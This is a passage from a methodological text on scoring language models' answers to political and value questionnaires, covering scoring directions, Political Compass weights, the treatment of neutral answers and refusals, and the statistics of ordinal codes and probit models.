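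Some designs don't need scoring directions. Vasilyev's prompt defines a positive score as a benefit to the country for every action. In 95% of responses, the score had the same sign as the action's median score. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) compared models' answers with those of German parties instead of using scoring directions. It used the official rule of the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice tool, which gives a model 2 points for taking the same position as the party, 1 if exactly one of them is neutral, and 0 if they take opposite positions. If the positions are coded as −1, 0 and +1, the points equal 2 minus the distance between the two codes.

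When a statement needs a direction, the choice can be debatable. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) had language models judge what agreeing with each statement implied about cultural dimensions such as individualism. Each judgement was −2, −1, +1 or +2, so it set both a direction and a weight. Four people then scored a sample of the statements. On three of the six dimensions, two people's scores differed by an average of 1.16 to 1.20. Scores on the same side can differ by at most 1, so some pairs of people must have put the same statement on opposite sides.

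### One statement scored the wrong way

In this invented example, a researcher wants to measure two models' support for regulating AI from their answers to four statements. The scores are averages over many runs.

| Statement | Direction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should license the largest AI models | + | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Companies should be free to release AI models without outside testing | − | −1.5 | −0.4 |
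| Existing laws are enough to deal with AI | − | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| An independent agency should inspect AI laboratories | + | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| **Average, scored correctly** | | **+0.60** | **+0.50** |
| **Average, second statement not reversed** | | **−0.15** | **+0.30** |

With the correct directions, A's average is (0.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 4 = +0.60. If the researcher forgets to reverse the statement about outside testing, A appears to oppose regulation and B appears to support it more than A does. The error changes an average by twice the statement's score divided by the number of statements, which is 2 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.75 for A and 0.2 for B. The error is therefore largest for models whose scores on that statement are furthest from zero, and adding more runs does not reduce it.

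Independent scoring can catch such errors before the analysis, since any statement the scorers disagree on is worth rereading. Kour's team used Llama 3.3 70B to generate the questions and their codes, then checked each direction by hand. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) had people and three models judge the directions of the Political Compass statements. Agreement between the people and the models was 0.726 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

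The answers can also help show whether a statement was scored in the right direction. Models that score high on the other statements should usually score high on this one too, so a negative correlation across models is a warning sign. A large spread in the scores can be another. On Dong's six Democratic statements, GPT-4o averaged +2.43 with a standard deviation of only 0.57. One of the six, "The rich are too highly taxed", needed reversing. If its average was typical of the six, forgetting to reverse it would have lowered the overall average to about +1.6 and raised the standard deviation to about 1.9.

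Average strength doesn't reveal whether a question has been given the wrong direction, because Kour and colleagues calculated it by averaging the absolute values of the codes, which are the same in either direction. Their consistency measure, 1 minus the standard deviation of the question averages within a topic, would usually fall if a question had the wrong direction, but it also falls when a model actually takes different sides on different questions.

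A researcher can also tell the model to answer first as a committed supporter and then as a committed opponent. The supporter should score higher than the opponent on every correctly scored statement. This check works only if the model can play the roles. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, most models told to answer as authoritarian leftists moved left on economic statements but did not become more authoritarian on social ones.

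A statement can fail these checks even though its direction is correct. In *Probable but Not Valid*, every model distinguished less sharply than people did between ordinary statements and reversed ones. One model averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", while people averaged 1.86. If all the reversed statements look wrong, the models may be misreading negative wording or agreeing regardless of content (acquiescence). If only one looks wrong, an error in its scoring direction is more likely.

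### Weights in the Political Compass Test

According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), the Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four response options and no neutral one. Rather than just assigning +1 or −1 to each answer, the test calculates two coordinates from weighted sums of the answers. The economic axis runs from left to right and the social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10. The publisher keeps the weights secret, so researchers have had to reconstruct them.

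Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social statements and starting values of 0.38 and 2.41. It divides the scores by 8.0 on the economic axis and 19.5 on the social one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* made a new reconstruction by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and fitting weights to the coordinates it returned. The typical error was about 0.003 points on 50 sets left out of the fitting.

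| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted statements, Gurgurov and colleagues | 17 | 45 |
| Weighted statements, *Navigating the digital spectrum* | 18 | 43 |
| Average points between a statement's extreme options | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| Variance of the coordinate under random answers | 3.91 | 1.54 |
| Statements split by the direction of agreement | 9 and 9 | 12 and 31 |

The last three rows come from the newer reconstruction. Its counts add up to 61 because one statement, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, has no weight. The researchers confirmed on the website that its answer makes no difference. Apart from that, the two reconstructions differ on only one statement, which is on the economic axis in the newer one and the social axis in the older one.

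Each economic statement has a larger weight because fewer statements cover an axis of the same length. Both 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 are about 20, the distance from −10 to +10. The larger weights also make the economic coordinate noisier when answers are random, because each statement's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight, and having fewer statements only partly offsets this.

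A different problem arises when more statements point in one direction than the other. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculated that a model that chose the first option, "strongly disagree", for every statement would score about (0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half. The economic axis has nine statements in each direction, so they cancel out. On the social axis, 31 statements push the score one way and 12 the other. The difference of 19 is 44% of the 43 statements, which would give 4.4 of the 10 points if all the weights were equal.

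Reversing the order of the options, as in the four versions described earlier, removes this artefact for a model that always picks the first option, but not for one that picks "strongly disagree" wherever it appears. Researchers who write their own questionnaire can avoid the problem by using equal numbers of statements in each direction, with equal total weights. With an existing questionnaire, they can average the statements in each direction separately and then average the two results, so that a constant answer scores 0. On the social axis, each statement in the group of 12 would then count about 2.6 times as much as each in the group of 31.

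## Scoring neutral answers, refusals and unreadable output

Some outputs don't match any response option. A model may decline to answer, list arguments on both sides, or produce text that the researcher's software cannot read. Researchers often record all of these as 0, the code for "neutral". The table shows five invented responses to the licensing statement that could all be scored 0.

| Response | What it expresses |
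|---|---|
| "License only the very largest models, with light rules." | a considered middle position |
| "I have no opinion about licensing." | no opinion |
| "The reasons for and against seem equally strong to me." | balanced reasons |
| "I don't take sides on political questions." | a refusal |
| "Licensing systems differ in several" (cut off) | unreadable output |

A neutral answer clearly belongs at the centre of the scale only when it expresses a middle position, and is harder to place when it reflects balanced reasons on both sides. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) asked six AI systems about subjects such as abortion and had two language models classify the answers. An answer counted as a position if the system endorsed a balanced view as its own, and as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either. Researchers cannot make this distinction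 when a model picks "neutral" from a list.

Refusals may also lean slightly to one side. In a pilot on abortion, Timoneda scored 700 answers by hand from 0 to 10. The two judge models later excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had given 347 of these a 5, the midpoint, and the other 208 a 6 or 7, slightly favoring legal abortion.

Unreadable output may be due more to the software than to the model. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Their first search missed 20 refusals because the model had used a curly apostrophe. Timoneda's two judges had trouble scoring very short answers. When asked for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems replied with little more than "Yes". The judges saw the reply without the question, and often one gave it 5 and the other 0, on a scale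 where 10 is the strongest condemnation. Timoneda rescored these answers as 10.

### Offering a neutral or refusal option

Without a neutral option, a model that favours neither side has to pick one or break the format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". These two options made up 48% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned all of them into apparent preferences.

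The neutral options also made the remaining answers more informative. The researchers ranked the values by each model's decisive answers and compared the ranking with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the questions about values included the neutral options. But when the dilemmas also included neutral options, so few decisive answers remained that the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

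A neutral option can also hide a preference. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between people from different groups, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James, without giving any relevant information. When a neutral option was available, the models chose a person less often, but the choices they made were still heavily skewed.

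Adding a separate refusal option distinguishes refusals from neutral answers and gives the model a readable way to decline, but it may also encourage refusals. The POBs survey offers both a neutral option and a refusal option on every question, and one of the two sample answers in its prompt is a refusal. That sample refuses by choosing "No opinion", which blurs the distinction between two of the meanings in the table.

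If the budget allows, a researcher can run the questions with and without the options that let the model avoid taking a side. Removing these options shows which side the model picks when it has to, while including them shows how often it picks a side at all.

### How often models decline to take a side

Rates in 2026 studies range from almost none to all answers, depending on the task and on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda found these rates when users asked whether abortion should be legal and then pressed for a direct answer:

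| System | Refusals on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% |

On climate change, Gemma refused 16% of the time and the others almost never.

Refusals are much rarer when the user asks for help with a text than when the user asks for the model's own view. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, they made up 0.9% of 146,350 outputs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10% for Grok 4.3. When asked for one side, these three models added the other side's arguments in 30–42% of cases, which the paper counts separately from refusals.

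The amount of context also affects how often a model refuses. Barmettler found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the Swiss referendum questions in German when it saw only a short summary, but 13% when it saw the full official text.

### One hundred runs, half of them refusals

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a model the licensing statement 100 times. The model agrees 40 times, disagrees 10 times and refuses 50 times. If the researcher codes answers from −2 to +2, the score depends heavily on how they treat the refusals.

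| Treatment of the 50 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as 0 | (40 − 10) / 100 | +0.30 |
| Drop them | (40 − 10) / 50 | +0.60 |
| Assume all hide "strongly disagree" | (40 − 10 − 100) / 100 | −0.70 |
| Assume all hide "strongly agree" | (40 − 10 + 100) / 100 | +1.30 |

The first two results differ by a factor equal to the share of runs with an answer:

score with refusals as 0 = share answered × score among the answers

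In this example, scoring refusals as 0 gives a mean of 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. It also lowers the standard error from 0.11 to 0.06, because it adds 50 zeros, all close to the mean.

The last two rows show that the full average must lie between −0.70 and +1.30, whatever answers the model would have given instead of refusing. The distance between these bounds is the refusal rate times the length of the scale, 0.5 × 4 = 2, so more runs will not reduce it if the refusal rate stays the same. The bounds are probably wider than necessary, since the model never answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". If the missing answers are all "agree" or "disagree", the range is −0.20 to +0.80. For the full average to be zero or below, the missing answers would have to average −0.60 or lower, because the visible answers average +0.60 and make up half of the total.

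The bounds make sense only if the researcher wants to know what the model would have answered had it not refused. If the researcher is studying what users see, a refusal is an observed result rather than missing data.

Barmettler used a simpler check on the Smartvote questionnaire. He excluded four models that refused more than 25% of the questions, and scored the remaining unreadable answers as 50, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. He then repeated the analysis with 0, 25, 75 and 100 instead. The models' average position stayed clearly away from the centre of parliament each time.

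### When dropping refusals biases a comparison

Dropping refusals does not bias the average if they are unrelated to the answers the model would otherwise have given. If a technical fault makes a random tenth of the runs unreadable, the rest are still a fair sample, though a smaller one.

Leaving refusals out of a pooled average can mislead when a model refuses some statements more than others. Suppose two models each score +1 whenever they answer one statement and −1 whenever they answer another, with 100 runs per statement. Model A always answers, so its average is 0. Model B refuses to answer the second statement in 80 runs, so its pooled average is (100 − 20) / 120 ≈ +0.67. B appears to agree more, even though both models give the same answers when they do answer. Averaging each statement separately, then averaging those two scores, gives 0 for both models.

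That remedy fails when a model never answers a statement. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compared models only on survey questions that all of them had answered. This removed eight questions, most of them on controversial subjects or specific institutions, so the comparison omits some questions on which models might differ most.

Refusal rates can also depend on which side a model is asked to argue or which group it is asked to portray. *Clash of Languages* (2026) asked 11 models to write for, against or neutrally on 14 topics. Only about 1% of the responses were refusals, but the models declined to write against a proposal 2.86 times as often as for it. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B played survey respondents answering questions about abortion. It refused to answer for 8.1% of the White characters and 75% of those whose race was "Other".

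Refusals can affect even the sign of the average score. In Barmettler's study, Mistral refused 42% of the referendum questions in Romansh and voted yes on 82% of the rest. That is about 23 yes votes, 5 no votes and 20 refusals. With yes as +1 and no as −1, the score is +0.64 without the refusals, but it would be −0.04 if every refusal had been a no.

Scoring refusals as harmless can make unequal treatment look smaller. Kashif and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about people with mental health conditions. It refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. One judge model flagged bias 2.38 times as often in the answers about North Koreans as in those about Americans. When the researchers included the refusals, most of which the judge rated as unbiased, the ratio fell to 2.03.

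Worst-case bounds are often too wide to settle such comparisons. Timoneda also used narrower bounds, from Lee (2009), to compare what systems told strongly liberal and strongly conservative users about abortion. DeepSeek answered 26% of the liberals' questions and 16% of the conservatives'. The method assumes that if DeepSeek answered a question from a conservative, it would also have answered the same question from a liberal. On that assumption, about 40% of its answers to liberals were to questions it would not have answered for a conservative. Removing the highest 40% of all its answers to liberals gives a lower bound, and removing the lowest 40% instead gives an upper bound. The resulting bounds on the difference between the two groups were 7.8 and 8.4 points on the scale from 0 to 10, compared with worst-case bounds of −6.3 and +9.5.

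### Unusable answers by model and language

Gurgurov and colleagues counted an answer as unusable if the model refused, made an error or referred to being a language model instead of choosing an option. The Political Compass test has 62 statements and offers no neutral or refusal option. The table shows the number of unusable answers out of 62, averaged over 11 instruction wordings.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Aya 8B | Aya 32B | Three Qwen3 models |
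|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| German | 11.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 0–0.1 |
| Spanish | 27.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Persian | 5.5 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 24.8 | 0–0.9 |
| Russian | 29.3 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0–2.0 |

These figures are labelled as percentages in the study's text but as counts in its table. Counts fit better, because several entries have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which is what one unusable answer under one of the 11 wordings would produce. In percentages, the same answer would give a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the figures are counts, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a usable answer to 47% of the statements in Russian and to fewer than 1% in English.

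The study found a significant difference between this model's Russian and English positions on the social axis, and suggests that such differences between languages reflect ideology. But the two positions may be based on different sets of statements. If the scoring skips unanswered statements, a position based on half the questionnaire can shift even when the remaining answers don't change. The problem also affects the study's attempt to push Llama 3.1 8B towards liberal answers by changing its internal activations. In Turkish, one setting raised the number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half the test.

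### Refusals as a separate direction

Kour and colleagues score refusals in the POBs survey differently depending on the purpose. When they measure how strong a model's opinions are, they count a refusal as 0, the same as "neutral". This suits their aim of finding models that avoid extreme positions, since refusing is one way to do that. They also use 0 when they measure how far apart two models are.

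Their reliability measure asks how similar a model's five answers to the same question are. Here they give refusals the value 0.5i, because refusing expresses something different from being neutral. The i is the imaginary unit, and it places refusals in a second direction, at right angles to the line from −1 to +1. A refusal is therefore half a unit directly above "neutral", and Pythagoras' theorem gives its distance from the other options:

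- to neutral (0): 0.5
- to agree or disagree (±0.5): √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71
- to either "strongly" option (±1): √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12

A refusal is equally far from both sides and closest to "neutral", but not identical to it. Suppose a model answers "neutral" three times and refuses twice. Six of the ten possible pairs of answers differ, each by 0.5, so the average distance is 0.3. Reliability is 1 minus half of that, or 0.85. If refusals were scored as 0, the same as "neutral", reliability would be 1.

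The survey reports the share of valid answers beside each average position score. On abortion, where negative scores are pro-choice, some models refused so often that the ranking reverses depending on how refusals are treated. The last column multiplies the score by the share of valid answers, which approximates the score with refusals counted as 0.

| Model | Share answered | Score among answers | Approximate score with refusals as 0 |
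|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.88 | −0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 37% | −0.89 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | −0.35 | −0.35 |

GPT-4 Turbo has the most extreme score of the models when refusals are excluded and the mildest when they count as 0. It answered 9% of the time, which is about nine answers across 20 questions run five times each. Those answers could come from as few as two questions.

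### Reporting two numbers

A researcher can report how often the model agrees or disagrees, and its average score when it does, instead of choosing a code for refusals. For the 100 invented runs, these figures are 50% and +0.60. For a second model that agrees in 65 runs and disagrees in 35, they are 100% and +0.30. If refusals were scored as 0, both models would average +0.30. The researcher can also report the shares of neutral answers, refusals and unreadable outputs, so that readers can see why a model did not agree or disagree.

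Timoneda's results show that scoring refusals at the midpoint can make an effect look misleadingly small or large. The study measured how far each system's answers moved towards the user's views for each step on a five-step scale of political identity. On abortion, DeepSeek's answers moved 1.53 points per step with refusals excluded, but 0.36 with refusals scored at the midpoint. On climate change, midpoint scoring raised Gemma's figure from 0.20 to 0.69, because Gemma refused mainly users who doubted the science, and the midpoint was far below its usual answer.

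A score that averages only the answers that take a position can be based on very few answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in only 65 of its answers to users with a stated view on abortion, and in only ten on Catalan independence. Most users got no position, so the average is little evidence of what the model would tell them.

Some answers fall between the two categories. Kashif and colleagues recommend counting separately those that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer anyway. In their data, 28 of 160 answers about Americans did this, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans, the group for which the model refused more often.

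## Checking whether the result depends on the spacing of the codes

Assuming that the response options are evenly spaced can change which of two models scores higher. In an invented example, model A always answers "agree", while model B answers "strongly agree" half the time and "neutral" the other half.

| Code for "strongly agree" | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +1 | +0.75 | A |
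| +2 | +1 | +1 | tie |
| +3 | +1 | +1.5 | B |

All three codings keep the response options in the right order, and more runs would not settle which model agrees more. *Ordinal data* (2025), a blog post on statistics, compares the problem to weighing illnesses. A death is worse than a heart attack, but we can't infer from that ordering whether it is worse than two heart attacks or fifty.

### Stevens's rule and the replies to it

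The objection to averaging such codes goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 divided measurements into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio levels. As Williams (2021) explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, Stevens reasoned that several codings can record the same observations equally well, so researchers should use only analyses that give the same result under all of them. For ordinal data, these are all the codings that preserve the order. The mean does not meet this requirement, but the median does, because such recoding doesn't change which answer is in the middle.

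Williams illustrates the rule with four people who rated their satisfaction with life. The two pet owners chose the top two of four options, one each, and the other two people chose the bottom two. With codes from 1 to 4, a t-test comparing the groups gives a p-value of 0.106. With codes of 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, the p-value falls below 0.001. The pet owners score higher with both sets of codes, but the difference is significant only with the second. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses the ranks of the answers instead of their codes, gives a p-value of 0.33 with either set.

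Stevens himself allowed exceptions to the rule against averaging ordinal data, writing that "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results". Williams also sets out several objections to the rule. A researcher who codes answers from 1 to 4 may not care whether the conclusion would hold with codes of 1000 and 1002. Stevens's definition of interval data was also so loose that it would cover ratings of film quality if people had merely said which of two gaps in quality was larger, even if they could not compare such gaps meaningfully. And statistical tests make assumptions about how data and errors are distributed, not about levels of measurement.

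Defenders of averaging rely mainly on this last point. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) cites Norman (2010) as one of them. Norman argued that studies since the 1930s had shown that t-tests and similar methods still work well when the data break their assumptions. A simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, also found that such methods can handle data that are not normally distributed. The methods had slightly less power with rating scales than with continuous measurements, and samples about 25% larger would make up for the loss.

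This evidence is about whether a test reliably detects differences between average codes, not whether a higher average code means a more favourable attitude. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined the second question in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They assumed that a continuous attitude lies behind each answer, and compared average attitudes with average codes. Two groups with the same average attitude could get different average codes, and groups with different average attitudes could get the same average code. In some cases the group with the higher average attitude had the lower average code. In the three psychology journals they surveyed, every article that mentioned Likert and analysed ordinal data treated the codes as ordinary numbers.

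### Single questions and sums of many

The dispute is now mostly about scores summed over many statements rather than single questions. Some defenders argue that a sum is interval data even if each answer is ordinal. Williams replies that summing may bring the distribution of scores closer to a normal curve, but gives no way to check whether equal differences in score represent equal differences in attitude. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal answers did not reduce the errors.

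If models A and B each repeated their own pattern of answers on 20 statements, their averages would be the same as for one statement, and which was higher would still depend on the code for "strongly agree". Averaging over statements can help if uneven spacing favours A on some and B on others, but not if one model uses the strong options more than the other on nearly every statement. That is likely when the models differ in how they use the scale.

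In their 2026 review, Syiem and Velloso take no side on summed scores, and their survey of current practice suggests that researchers haven't settled the matter either. They classified 527 statistical tests on ordinal data in 94 papers sampled from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction. Of these tests, 319 relied on distances between the codes, including 154 of types that researchers often choose to avoid distributional assumptions. One such test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data, subtracts one code from the other in each pair before ranking the differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 2 as equal to a change from 4 to 5. When researchers use it to compare two language models on the same statements, the result can therefore still depend on the spacing of the codes.

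### When the order of two means cannot change

A researcher can check whether any change of spacing could reverse a comparison. Let d₁ to d₄ be the four steps between neighbouring codes, from the bottom of the scale to the top. The code of each answer is the lowest code plus all the steps below that answer, so the mean is:

mean = lowest code + d₁ × (share above "strongly disagree") + d₂ × (share above "disagree") + d₃ × (share above "neutral") + d₄ × (share above "agree")

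When one model's mean is subtracted from another's, the lowest code cancels, leaving the sum of each step's size times the difference between the two models' shares of answers above that step. If the first model's share is at least as large at all four steps, its mean cannot be lower, whatever the step sizes. If its share is larger at one step and smaller at another, its mean will be higher when the step where it has the larger share is made large enough, and lower when the other step is.

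Two means keep the same order under every increasing coding exactly when the cumulative distributions of the answers do not cross. A cumulative distribution gives the share of answers at or below each option, and two of them cross if one is higher at some options and lower at others. Schnuerch and colleagues call the absence of a crossing stochastic dominance and recommend checking for it before comparing means or medians.

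Models A and B fail the test. A has a larger share of answers above "neutral" (all of them, compared with half of B's), but B has a larger share above "agree" (half, compared with none of A's). A's lead is 0.5 × d₃ − 0.5 × d₄, so A is ahead whenever the step from "neutral" to "agree" is larger than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Uneven spacing between the codes could reverse a result that fails the test, but the test doesn't show how uneven the spacing would have to be. Schnuerch and colleagues analysed a survey from March 2020 in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their state officials were responding to Covid-19.

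| Rating | Trump | State officials | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 24% | 21% | +3 |
| Good or better | 49% | 70% | −21 |
| Fair or better | 68% | 92% | −24 |

With equal steps of 1, state officials lead by 0.21 + 0.24 − 0.03 = 0.42. For Trump to lead, the step from "good" to "excellent" would have to be larger than 15 if the other two stayed at 1. Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask who was rated better. Someone willing to rule out a 15-fold difference between steps could still say that state officials had the higher average.

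The crossing is informative because it reflects a partisan divide. Within each party, the distributions do not cross. Republicans rated Trump higher than state officials, and Democrats did the reverse. When two language models' distributions cross, splitting the answers by statement, language or prompt wording may also reveal the reason.

When samples are small, the cumulative shares can also cross by chance. With 100 independent runs per model, the difference between two shares near 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a crossing of 3 points would be weak evidence. Schnuerch and colleagues use Bayes factors, which compare how well different hypotheses predicted the data. The full survey gave overwhelming evidence of a crossing, but when they divided all the counts by ten, the evidence against dominance fell to about 8 to 1.

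Passing the test guarantees only the order of the means. In Williams's pet example, the distributions do not cross, but the p-value still depends heavily on the codes.

The Mann–Whitney test, a rank test, ignores the researcher's spacing of the codes but substitutes its own, which depends on how many answers fall into each option. Williams notes that the test's result does not depend on the codes, and Syiem and Velloso consider it suitable for ordinal data. However, *Ordinal data* objects that ranks are also numbers, and that adding them up requires deciding how much one difference counts against another. Models A and B tie on this test because a random answer from B is above a random answer from A half the time and below it half the time.

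### When the sign of one mean can change

For a single model, the main risk is that a different spacing changes the side the score appears to take. Suppose the codes are symmetric: −b, −a, 0, +a and +b, with b larger than a. Writing SA, A, D and SD for the shares of "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", the mean is:

mean = b × SA + a × A − a × D − b × SD

Replacing b with a + (b − a) and collecting the terms gives:

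mean = a × (SA + A − D − SD) + (b − a) × (SA − SD)

The first bracket is the net agreement. The second is the share strongly agreeing minus the share strongly disagreeing, or the strong balance. If both have the same sign, the mean has that sign under every symmetric coding. The mean's sign can change only if the two have opposite signs.

In an invented example, a model answers "agree" in 60% of runs and "strongly disagree" in 40%. Its net agreement is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and its strong balance is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. In the table, a stays at 1 and b varies.

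| b | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (three-value coding) | 0.2 − 0 × 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 − 2 × 0.4 | −0.6 |

The model agrees more often than it disagrees, but it disagrees more strongly. Neither sign is an error, since each follows from a different view of how much strength should count. When the two brackets have opposite signs, the mean is zero at this ratio:

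b / a = 1 − (net agreement / strong balance)

Here the break-even point is 1 + 0.2 / 0.4 = 1.5. The five answers about licensing have no break-even point because their net agreement (+0.4) and strong balance (+0.2) are both positive.

The same formula works for averages over many statements. The researcher reverses the statements with a negative scoring direction, averages the net agreement and the strong balance over all statements, and then compares two models using the differences between the models' averages. Model A's net agreement is 0.5 higher than model B's and its strong balance is 0.5 lower, so the break-even ratio is 1 + 0.5 / 0.5 = 2, which is why the two models tie with codes from −2 to +2.

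All of this depends on the codes being symmetric. If "agree" and "disagree" can be at different distances from "neutral", the sign of the mean can change for any model that gives answers on both sides of "neutral". This follows from the test for crossing distributions. A positive mean is higher than the mean of a model that always answers "neutral", and the two models' distributions cross whenever the first model sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees.

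### The cumulative probit model

Instead of choosing the distances between response options, a researcher can estimate them. The cumulative probit model, also known as the ordered probit model, assumes that behind every answer is a position on a continuous scale that nobody can observe. The positions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, divide the scale into five regions, one per response option. A position below τ₁ produces "strongly disagree", one between τ₁ and τ₂ produces "disagree", and so on up to "strongly agree" above τ₄. The probability of option k is the share of the normal distribution between its two thresholds:

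P(option k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ) / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The lowest option has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), the normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds around an option are −1 and +1. The option's probability is then 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

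The hidden scale has no natural zero or unit, so the software usually sets μ to 0 and σ to 1 for one group, then estimates the thresholds and how far the other groups are from that group. Syiem and Velloso did this with 102 ratings of the usefulness of a training method, on a scale from 1 to 5. The thresholds were −2.59, −1.88, −1.14 and −0.25, which makes options 2, 3 and 4 about 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 units wide. Equal spacing was therefore a fair approximation for the middle of their scale.

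Average codes can rank two groups incorrectly even when the thresholds are evenly spaced. In this invented example, the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. Model C's positions have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and model D's have an average of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Model | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Mean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
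| C | 0.0% | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.9% | +1.00 |
| D | 8.1% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 19.5% | 46.0% | +0.85 |

D has the higher average position but the lower mean code. Many of D's positions are far above 1.5, but none can count for more than +2, while its low positions still pull the mean down. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* describes this kind of reversal. If both models answered 50 statements this way, the average would put them in the same wrong order with a smaller standard error. A probit model that forces both standard deviations to be equal cannot represent this difference either, so the researcher has to let the standard deviations differ.

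It is less clear how often the choice of method matters in practice. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of training in virtual reality whose original analysis had found no significant differences in nine ratings of workload. Using the probit model, they found two, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04. But each rating involved three comparisons with a reference condition, so one or two of the 27 p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The two methods' confidence intervals differed only slightly for physical demand, the rating Syiem and Velloso examined most closely.

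### Fitting the probit model to language models

Comparing positions makes sense only if the thresholds are the same for every language model. This is doubtful, because models differ in how readily they choose extreme options. Suppose two models have the same position, but one rarely chooses "strongly agree". With shared thresholds, the probit model can fit the different answers only by giving the two models different positions or standard deviations, so it may show a difference in attitude that does not exist.

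Estimating separate thresholds for each language model does not solve this for a single statement. Five shares that add up to 1 contain only four independent numbers, enough to determine four thresholds but not the position as well. The probit model can then reproduce any set of answers exactly, so Schnuerch and colleagues call it "vacuous". Lowering all the thresholds by 0.5 has the same effect on the answers as raising the position by 0.5. Statements with opposite scoring directions can help, because lower thresholds make a language model agree more with all of them, whereas a change of position makes it agree more with some and less with others.

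Language models also often repeat the same answer, which causes a different problem. If a model always answers "strongly agree", a higher position always fits the data better, so there is no finite best estimate. If it always answers "agree", and the standard deviation σ is fixed at 1 with thresholds one unit apart, the probit model can give that answer a probability of at most 38%. If σ can vary, it shrinks towards zero, and every position between the two thresholds fits equally well.

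Options that nobody chooses can also make estimation difficult. In another of Syiem and Velloso's reanalyses, people rated physical demand from 0 to 10, but the software could estimate only seven of the ten thresholds because too few answers were at the low end. A Bayesian version, which starts from a prior assumption about plausible values, gives finite estimates in such cases. But when a language model never varies its answer, the size of the estimate depends largely on that assumption.

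The normal distribution is also an assumption. A model might answer "agree" in 60% of runs and "strongly disagree" in the rest, and never choose "neutral" or "disagree". If other models' answers show that those two options each cover part of the scale, no single normal distribution can fit this pattern. Comparing the predicted share of each option with the observed share reveals the mismatch.

### Medians, net agreement and other codings

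Simpler summaries avoid estimating thresholds, but each discards something different. The table applies them to three of the invented models.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | 60% "agree", 40% "strongly disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, codes −2 to +2 | +1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Median | agree | undetermined | agree |
| Net agreement | +1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Strong balance | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

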